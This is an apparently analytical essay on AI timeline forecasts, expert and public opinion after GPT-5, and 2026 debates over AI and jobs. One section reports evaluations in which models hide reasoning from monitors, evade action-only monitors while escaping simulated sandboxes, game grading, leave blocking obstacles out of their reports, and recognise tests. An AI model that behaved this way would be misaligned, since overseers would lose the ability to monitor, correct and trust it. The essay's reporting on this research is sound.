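*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time, d, as five months, which puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic employees, after a correction, implied a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months. Using that figure would move the date to November 2027, so a six-week change in one uncertain input shifts the forecast by six months.

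The November revision was larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest single influence was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall multiplier were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI's own contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4, and a result at the low end would be much less surprising.

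The revision is still hard to explain by market mood, because the forecasters became more confident in the technology while AI shares were falling. The earlier reversal, from later dates to earlier ones, isn't suspicious in itself, because the test for beliefs that move too much allows a good deal of back and forth.

None of this is a new estimate of conditional risk. The authors called for an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to keep such systems under control. They already held a similar view when they wrote *AI 2027*, and the new dates made it urgent.

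### Nearly everyone expected too little

Todd's October 2026 review scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own from the expert panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

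| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
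| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | Todd: 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast missed by more on the two tests than the table shows. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar miss over a shorter period. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. The next one, Claude Opus 4.6, managed about 12. In March, Cotra (2026) judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was already much too low. The 12-hour measurement was very rough, with a margin of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests had become too easy to give a more precise one.

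Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates seem more common than they are. If AI passes a December forecast by October, the forecast is already a miss, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 couldn't be proved too high before then, and he thought it might be too optimistic. The questions also overlap, since better models improve results in mathematics, programming and sales together, so ten misses in the same direction may reflect one surprise. Forecasters were right, as Todd agrees, to expect little effect by now on GDP and employment, which matter a great deal to most people.

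Other forecasts look more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed one-year forecasts for 2025 and found that the median was mostly close to the actual result. On the math benchmark FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Those forecasters expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026, so an accurate forecast was possible. The largest miss was on a test of computer-hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's predictions about 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall.

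Todd says he made his mistake because, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began after 2024 would last. He guessed about halfway between the slower and faster trends, which was reasonable but turned out badly. Forecasters evidently don't always expect too little. The pace of progress in *AI 2027*, which many readers took for science fiction, was only moderately too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised that to about 75%. By August their group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

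Evidence then emerged that model training had itself sped up. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. The data come from one company and one kind of text, and nobody knows exactly how much a given drop in loss improves ability. Still, the record would be very surprising if AI had reached a plateau, so it should change people's estimates of timing, though less for those who already expected fast progress.

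### Evidence on whether people can keep control

Researchers can't determine conditional risk from test scores alone, because a model that proves theorems may be easy or hard to supervise. They have to check that separately, and one of their main methods is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, where plans to cheat or deceive have often been visible.

That method is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In another test, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, and recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible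 reasoning.

These results suggest that loss of control is somewhat more likely, but they measure what models can do rather than what they tend to do. The models in the sandbox test were following instructions to escape. A model that can hide its reasoning is less dangerous if it has no tendency to misuse that ability, and the evidence about tendencies is more mixed.

Some recent test results are reassuring. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that its November models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor and did about as well on most other alignment tests. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although it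 occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of trustworthiness if the model can recognize the test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests, according to passages from OpenAI's safety documentation that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Suppose a trustworthy model passes 95% of the time, while an untrustworthy one passes 50% of the time if it can't recognize the test and 90% of the time if it can. A pass then favors trustworthiness by 1.9 to 1 if the model can't recognize the test, but by less than 1.1 to 1 if it can. Google's and OpenAI's results are useful, but they can't fully offset a loss of visibility, because the credibility of such tests depends partly on that visibility.

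Timing and conditional risk may also be less separate than in the invented example. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that holds, the acceleration in OpenAI's data brings powerful AI closer and makes it harder to monitor. A forecaster could then reasonably raise both estimates in response to the same news.

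Some prominent researchers have become more worried about losing control of AI. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). "Meaningful" could be 2% or 30%, so the statement can't be plotted as a probability, and "very near term" combines the size of the risk with its timing. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This policy preference doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is, since someone who puts the chance at 3% might want a pause, while someone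 at 20% might oppose one because they expect a rival country to carry on.

### Objections to using experts as a benchmark

Experts also follow fashion. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past periods of optimism and pessimism about AI and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because earlier boasts had embarrassed the field. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended a safety meeting that October, describes fellow academics as still averse to futuristic speculation and traces the habit to that period. Forecasters also defer to one another. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time was longer than the data suggested to him because he partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, so the group's forecasts are not independent.

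The best way to avoid mistaking market mood for new evidence is to ask which input to a forecast changed. When a forecaster says that a doubling time fell from 5.5 months to four because of new measurements, a reader can look up the measurements, but a reader can't check a claim that "the mood has shifted." Todd also found that superforecasters and academics mostly erred toward caution, whereas hype should have made them expect too much.

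Another complaint is that many experts make their living from AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may believe what suits their employer, or they may have seen better models. The interviews don't show which, but Todd found that company leaders' views proved closer to the truth than those of people with nothing to gain, which gives some support to the second explanation. Having a stake in AI clearly does distort some of the underlying data. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic employees estimated that AI sped up their work by about 4 times on average, while a METR study measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR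 thought its own figure was too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Financial stakes explain alarm about control less well. The AI company employees who signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, though many of them presumably own shares whose value depends on fast progress. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 20 of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so the concern extended well beyond one company.

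Experts also select themselves, first by entering the field and then by answering surveys. People who expect little from AI are less likely to go into the field, and people who expect disaster are more likely to work on safety. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, although most groups it could compare responded at similar rates. This selection makes it much harder to tell whether the true risk is 5% or 15%. As with polls of the public, it distorts comparisons over time less, provided that the same kind of people answer each time.

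Forecasters can also give ranges that are too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various future AI results. On his example question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome. Readers were overconfident on every question. The median forecast from such a group can still be useful, but a forecaster's stated certainty should carry less weight.

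The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of extinction. Conditional forecasts of risk add another difficulty. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill carries over to other kinds, such as what would happen if some other event came first.

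In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts scored about the same on the questions that came due, but their estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. Their record on those questions therefore does little to settle which estimate is better, and averaging the two would not resolve the disagreement. It would be more useful to ask forecasters about steps toward or away from losing control that could happen by a set date, such as whether the UK institute's monitors will catch a larger share of escape attempts in a year's time. Those answers could be scored while they still matter, and people who disagree about extinction would have to say in advance which results would change their minds.

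## The skeptical turn after GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and within two days the White House's AI adviser had declared the doomers wrong. This is the clearest case for applying the steps described so far, because the event has an exact date and the skeptics published their reasons.

### Who said what

Expectations for GPT-5 were very high. Obsolete recounts that Altman had said the model felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every topic and made him feel "useless relative to the AI". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence". The launch went badly. OpenAI cut off its older models without warning and soon had to restore them. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* also describes misleading graphs, usage limits and a faulty router, the software that decides which version of the model answers a question.

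Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* collected the first verdicts the next day. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, saw "the plateau", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, saw "diminishing returns". That summer Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. *AGI was tech's holy grail. Now even its biggest champions are hedging* quotes a description of all this as a "wholesale vibe shift", though the statements are about quite different things.

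| Speaker | Claim | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | No model is running away from the others | AI takeover, then job loss |
| Sriram Krishnan | Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | Timing |
| Fleuret and Marcus | Building bigger models no longer brings large gains | Speed of progress |
| Altman and Schmidt | AGI is an unhelpful term or goal | Vocabulary and priorities |
| Rohit Krishnan, an essayist | Doomers are waking up | Extinction and job loss |

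Only Sacks and Rohit Krishnan disputed catastrophe directly. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, Krishnan wrote that he sensed "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers". He attributed it to GPT-5's poor reception (though he thought the model amazing), a year without serious harm, and companies' slow progress in putting AI to use. But he named no doomer who had changed their mind, and his own view was not new, as he had earlier called the fear of extinction a modern version of old apocalypse myths.

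MIT Technology Review interviewed people who, according to skeptics, had changed their minds about AI risk, and published their answers in December. They had moved their forecast dates slightly but had not changed their view of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Sriram Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". Jeffrey Ladish, another safety researcher, said "Thank God we have more time". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought that even if AGI were 30 years away, many people should be working on the problem now.

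### From a disappointing model to a lower risk

The skeptics' best argument has four steps, though few of them spelled out all four:

1. GPT-5 fell short of expectations.
2. AI progress is therefore slowing.
3. AGI is therefore not near.
4. Catastrophe is therefore unlikely.

The first step is true if the expectations were Altman's, but much less true if they came from people who extrapolate trends. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford compared the release with his own prediction for METR's measure of task length. The table sets that comparison beside scores from OpenAI and from Epoch AI's page of test results, also titled *GPT-5*.

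| Measure | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task completed half the time (METR) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Wildeford's forecast: 2 hours 54 minutes |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74.9% | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1: 74.5% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025, no tools) | 94.6% | OpenAI's earlier o3: 88.9% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 10% | xAI's Grok 4: 16% |
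| Epoch AI's index of many tests | 150 | Leading models from OpenAI and xAI earlier that summer: 147 |

GPT-5's task length fell short of the forecast by about a third of a doubling. If the length doubles every 170 days, as Redwood Research expected at the time, the model was roughly two months behind schedule. Even this gap may be noise, because Wildeford had given a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours and METR's measurement could have been off by an hour or more.

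GPT-5 was slightly ahead of its competitors overall, but some of its leads were very small. Its lead on SWE-bench was about two tasks, and OpenAI ran only 477 of the test's 500. Wildeford notes that GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 when Epoch AI ran the test itself. Saying that GPT-5 "fell short" is therefore fair if people expected a leap, but wrong if they expected the trend to continue.

Many people were also comparing GPT-5 with models a few months old. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements, as it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It used different tests for the two comparisons, so they can't show that the gains were equally large. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people had already seen much of what might have amazed them in GPT-5.

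### Was progress slowing?

The best support for the second step comes from how OpenAI built GPT-5. Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model, said that each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power in pretraining as the one before, but that GPT-5 did not. Transformer concluded that GPT-5 was not a test of scaling, so its modest gains could not show that scaling had failed.

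That reply is only partly convincing, because OpenAI presumably had reasons for not making a much bigger model. Redwood Research took the decision as some evidence that the company expected little from further pretraining. Newport made a similar point in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, which compares pretraining to building a car and later training to tuning it. In Newport's account, the industry turned to later training once bigger models stopped bringing big improvements. Wildeford gives a more mundane reason, that the hardware for a model ten times the size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest step in pretraining so far, probably wouldn't be ready until the end of the year.

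METR found that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling faster in 2025 than in 2024, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* described the claim that AI had hit a wall as an example of "expectations shaping reality".

A skeptic could still distrust the measurements because formal tests tend to use problems whose answers are easy to check, and reinforcement learning, the training method behind most of that year's gains, works best on those problems. Wildeford acknowledges this, and he found that GPT-5's writing got worse when it spent longer thinking. It was therefore reasonable in August 2025 to think that everyday usefulness was improving slowly. But fears of rapid self-improvement depend mostly on programming and research skills, and the available data suggested that programming skills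 were improving quickly.

### Was AGI no longer near?

GPT-5's release was new evidence that should have lowered anyone's probability of AGI by 2026 or 2027. The o3 results that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 were good enough to suggest that reinforcement learning might bring enormous gains within months. Wildeford argued that if this were so, GPT-5 should have been a large improvement, and it was not.

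Forecasts for later dates hardly moved. Wildeford kept his median at 2033, and Redwood Research lowered its probability of fully automated AI research by 2033 by only five percentage points. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* notes that the Metaculus forecast for AGI slipped from 2030 to 2033 over the year, and counts this as another in a series of postponements. Repeated delays give fair reason to doubt a forecaster's method, but a three-year delay falls far short of "effectively proven wrong". Lowering a probability from 25% to 1% requires evidence that is 33 times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near. Redwood Research's larger revision, for automation by 2029, was based on a whole year of results and implied a ratio of about two.

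A model that matches the trend is also evidence against a plateau. One of Wildeford's readers noted that such a result should narrow the range of plausible dates more than it moves the middle, making both very early and very late dates less likely. Redwood Research similarly reasoned that 2025 had made it less likely that progress would level off soon after GPT-4. Sriram Krishnan used only the evidence against very early dates.

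His claim was well supported if by "imminent" he meant within six months or a year, but not if he meant within five years, the period that matters for most policy.

### Did lower risk follow?

The fourth step fails even if the first three succeed. In the earlier illustration based on Redwood Research's revision, a year of slower-than-expected progress lowered the risk of catastrophe only from 10% to 9%, because a delay mostly changes when the danger arrives.

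The skeptics have a fair point that evidence should count in both directions. Hinton, Bengio and others began their public warnings soon after GPT-4 impressed them. Anyone who found GPT-4 alarming but dismissed GPT-5 as meaningless was being inconsistent, because an estimate that would rise after a strong release should fall after a weak one. Most of the researchers MIT Technology Review interviewed were consistent, since they adjusted their timelines. They had no comparable reason to lower their estimates of how dangerous advanced AI would be if it were built.

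OpenAI's announcement contained some mixed evidence on how dangerous the model was. In a sample of conversations resembling real use, the share of deceptive answers fell from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 confidently described the missing pictures 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. But the company treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applied its stricter safeguards. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Sacks mentioned neither this evidence nor Barnes's view that the industry was not on track to "safely handle" models that could work for days on their own.

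### Two other routes to reassurance

Sacks rejected the claim that progress had stalled. In his post, as Marginal Revolution reprinted it, he praised "strong improvement" across the leading companies. He argued that doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the best model improves itself and leaves the rest behind, but that the leading models were close in performance and kept overtaking one another.

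The leading models were indeed bunched together. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 was three points ahead of the nearest rivals in the comparison and five ahead of Google's. But this shows only that a takeoff had not already begun. *AI 2027* put the takeoff in 2027, so someone who believed that scenario would also have expected to see competing companies in August 2025, and for them the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Sacks partly conceded this when he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

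He also argued that many competing models would keep any one company, government or AI from dominating the rest. That is a good answer to the fear of a single all-powerful system, but it does little to address misuse, since anyone can use the cheap open models he welcomed. Competition may also leave each company less time to check whether it can control what it builds. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", although the lack of runaway AI is weak evidence that ordinary AI can't replace office workers. Lichtenberg pointed to a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them linked to AI or "technological updates". The figure offered little reassurance, though employers' stated reasons for layoffs are not very reliable.

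The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a better argument for calm in an essay in April 2025, four months before GPT-5. They see AI as a normal technology, which they expect to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly. That would leave time to notice problems and fix them. Rohit Krishnan's essay makes much the same argument. He adds that engineers make technology safe as they build it, since nobody would buy a car that regularly blew up.

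In a YouGov survey of 1,122 adult citizens that month, 11% used AI tools every day and 30% never did, which is consistent with this view. The argument doesn't depend on how good GPT-5 was, so it is more robust than the four-step version, but for the same reason the release gave people little reason to accept it. Its main gap is AI used inside AI companies, since a system that automates its developer's research doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt it. The car comparison also assumes that failures are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive.

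In November, El Louadi (2025) made an academic version of the skeptical case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The paper argued that we should update towards skepticism because none of the ingredients of an AI catastrophe, such as sustained self-improvement, had appeared in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". Their absence justifies only a small update, because no machine could do useful AI research for nearly all of that time, so both believers and skeptics would have expected none of these ingredients to appear.

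El Louadi also presents a chart of diminishing returns, in which spending rises sharply while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falls from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores are capped at 100%, and leading models were already near 90%, so gains had to shrink however fast AI was improving.

### The August 2025 polls

Three national polls were under way in the days after the release, but only one included a question with usable earlier results. In the YouGov survey of 8 to 11 August, which began the day after the launch, 45% expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 32% expected positive effects. On what appears to be the same question, YouGov found 47% negative in June and 46% the following March. The two-point fall between June and August is within its margin of error of about 5.5 points. These results show no sign that the public was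 reassured, either that week or in the following months.

That survey had no published question on extinction. The 16% who picked AI from a list of likely causes of human extinction come from the next survey, on 14 to 16 August. YouGov labels the item a tracking question, but its release gives no earlier American result, so the figure can't show a change.

The breakdown by party shows how that format can mislead. AI was picked by 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats. This doesn't show that Republicans were more afraid of it, because the gap is within its margin of error of about 7 points and respondents could choose only three causes. Climate change took one of those choices for 56% of Democrats, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI.

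The public disagreed with Sacks about jobs. In the same YouGov survey, 62% thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and 7% thought the reverse. Lange and Alper reported for Reuters on an Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, in which 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 77% were concerned that people would use it to stir up political chaos. Neither report gives an earlier result, so the polls show that worry about jobs was high but not whether it was rising or falling.

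The best evidence on opinion about extinction risk is still YouGov's longer series, where results were about the same in June and the following spring. They could have dipped in the autumn and recovered between those surveys.

### Share prices, chips and state laws

Doubts about AI's dangers appeared before share prices fell, so the fall did not prompt them. The Nasdaq closed at a record high on 8 August, the day between GPT-5's release and Sacks's post. It dropped about 1.5% on 19 August, a few days after Altman told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI, and talk of a bubble grew through the autumn.

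Private investors were also optimistic. Transformer reported in the week of the release that OpenAI was discussing a share sale at a valuation of around $500 billion, up from $157 billion at the end of 2024. At the start of the year, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had projected a combined annualized revenue of about $17 billion by the end of 2025, and Wildeford now expected $32 billion. GPT-5 could make AGI seem further away while making AI companies seem more valuable. Wildeford considered it a modest scientific step but a good commercial one, because it was cheap, fast and simple enough for the 98% of ChatGPT users who paid nothing.

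Talk of an AI bubble may have helped the skeptical mood last. Obsolete lists it first among the developments that had put doomers on the defensive by December. El Louadi thought the bubble instead inflated fears of superintelligence. One episode is not enough evidence to tell which of them was right.

Political interest fits the timing better than market mood. That August the administration was processing licenses for Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, and senators were arguing over whether it should. Selling advanced chips to a rival is much easier to defend if AGI is far off. The administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that after Congress refused to pass a ten-year ban, President Trump tried to impose one by executive order in December. By January 2026, according to Fortune, Sacks was equating calls for stronger safety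 measures with deliberately giving up the AI race.

These goals predate GPT-5, but its release supplied a convenient argument for them. The argument could still be right, and facts could at least have contradicted Sacks's version. If GPT-5 had been far ahead of every rival, he couldn't have written that the models were bunched together.

Safety advocates were not neutral either, since they wanted new laws and public attention. Admitting that AGI looked further off than it had a year earlier was inconvenient for them, but most of those interviewed did so anyway. That makes the admission more credible than their statements that they were as alarmed as before.

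### Verdicts, with and without hindsight

Later progress counted against the idea of a plateau. Epoch AI ranked GPT-5 first of 136 models at its release and now ranks it 71st of 242. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 has risen from Grok 4's 16% to 96%. Forecasters who had pushed their dates back in 2025 pulled them forward again in 2026.

Lowering the odds of very early AGI in August 2025 was still reasonable, because the evidence available then supported it. None of that vindicates anyone's estimate of extinction risk, either. The mistake visible at the time was to treat "proven wrong" as certain and to draw conclusions about how dangerous AGI would be from when it might arrive. The percentages below are judgments about how likely each verdict is to be right.

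| Group | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| White House officials | Political interest explains the strength of their claims better than new evidence does | 70% |
| Commentators | The release drew attention to doubts that most of them already held | 75% |
| Company leaders | They changed how they talked about AGI, with no clear change in their view of the danger | 60% |
| Investors | Falling share prices did not set off the skeptical turn | 90% |
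| Safety researchers and forecasters | New evidence moved their dates slightly later and left conditional risk about the same | 85% |
| The public | General expectations of AI did not become much more positive | 90% |
| The public | Concern about extinction did not fall much | 65% |

The figure for officials is not higher because outsiders cannot know what Sacks and Sriram Krishnan believed before GPT-5. They may have sincerely thought AGI unlikely all along and seen GPT-5 as confirmation. Company leaders are even harder to judge, since Altman had to explain a disappointing launch and also sell a product to people who had no interest in AGI.

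The two public verdicts differ because of which questions were asked. YouGov asked about AI's effect on society the week GPT-5 launched, but its published results include no measure of concern about extinction between June 2025 and the following spring. Asking about extinction again in September would have shown whether the skeptics had reassured anyone.

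## The softer talk about job losses in spring 2026

In May 2026, several executives who had warned that AI would cause mass job losses sounded more hopeful. No single event explains the change, whereas the skeptics of August 2025 were all reacting to one product. The main shifts to explain are those of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

### How far the executives moved

On 1 May, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not replace them, and that "jobs doomerism" was "likely long-term wrong" (Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*). Rogelberg reported that on 26 May Altman told an Australian bank's chief executive that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Altman had expected it to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then.

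Altman revised a forecast only in the second statement, and he hedged that revision by adding that the risk might still materialize. He had been fairly optimistic about the long term for years. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* quotes him writing in 2024 that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and Fortune (2026) reported that in December 2025 he called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer".

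Amodei's softer phase was short. Along with his 2025 warning about entry-level jobs, he had said that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. On 5 May 2026, at an event for the financial industry, he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill people's time. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that he immediately cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". He had never said that his original forecast was wrong, and in June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss".

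Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft is a doubtful example of this softening. In June he said that his February forecast of full automation had been about white-collar tasks, not jobs. His February wording did refer to tasks, though Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* presents the June statement as a retreat. That statement differs more from his position in 2024, when he called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools".

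Some of the apparent shift in opinion was a change in who was speaking most, since others who played down job losses had been optimistic all along. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs had dismissed the panic since at least late 2025. According to Noahpinion, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen were repeating old views more loudly. Andreessen's firm, a16z, published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*.

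### The evidence offered for calm

The most popular statistic concerned software engineers, whose work AI does unusually well. Axios reported that openings for them on the job site Indeed had risen by more than 18% in a year, while all openings had fallen by 4.3%. This counts against the idea that AI destroys a job as soon as it becomes good at the work. But this was only the highest level since November 2023, and openings don't always lead to hires. AI may even lead employers to post more jobs that they don't intend to fill.

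Figures on graduates were also encouraging. The AI Daily Brief cited the investor Anthony Pompliano, who had just announced that he'd changed his mind about AI and jobs. He noted that hiring of new graduates had risen 5.6% in a year, and that unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 had fallen from nearly 9% to almost 5%. These figures cover graduates in every field, so gains among nurses could hide losses among programmers. Unemployment in this group also tends to jump each summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so the size of the fall depends on which months are compared.

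The economic argument reached a wide audience on 3 May through Ezra Klein's column *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (Klein, 2026). Klein drew on the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper power had so many new uses that total demand for coal tripled. Similarly, if AI makes legal advice or software cheaper, customers may buy so much more that employers need as many people as before.

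Whether they do depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose AI lets each worker produce k times as much and prices fall in proportion. Then

new employment = old employment × k^(ε − 1)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If output per worker doubles, employment rises by 41% when ε is 1.5 and falls by 29% when ε is 0.5. Amodei's example is more demanding. If AI does 90% of a job, each worker can produce ten times as much, and customers must buy ten times as much just to keep everyone employed.

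Occupations have both grown and shrunk after new technology automated some of their work. Klein notes that people expected the electronic spreadsheet to put bookkeepers out of work after 1979, yet the number of accountants quadrupled over the next 40 years. This comparison overlooks the difference between bookkeepers and accountants. The number of bank tellers eventually fell sharply after cash machines arrived. Both changes took decades, and workers may have less time to adjust to AI.

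Klein also relies on the economist Alex Imas, who argues that as people get richer, they spend more on services where the human element matters, such as therapy, tutoring and coffee shops. Noahpinion is doubtful, citing people who pay extra for a driverless taxi to avoid talking to a driver. Klein's column is also less reassuring than its title. He thinks AI will probably take some jobs, and that the United States might handle the loss of 8 million worse than the loss of 80 million, because a smaller group is easier to ignore.

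The argument is a good reason to doubt that mass unemployment is inevitable, but it was more than 150 years old. Altman and Amodei could have considered it before they gave their warnings, so it explains their change of tone only if they had overlooked it.

### What the employment studies of 2026 can show

The most detailed study supports part of the optimists' case and contradicts another part. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, then followed employment from ChatGPT's launch to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

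Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in those groups, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing existing ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

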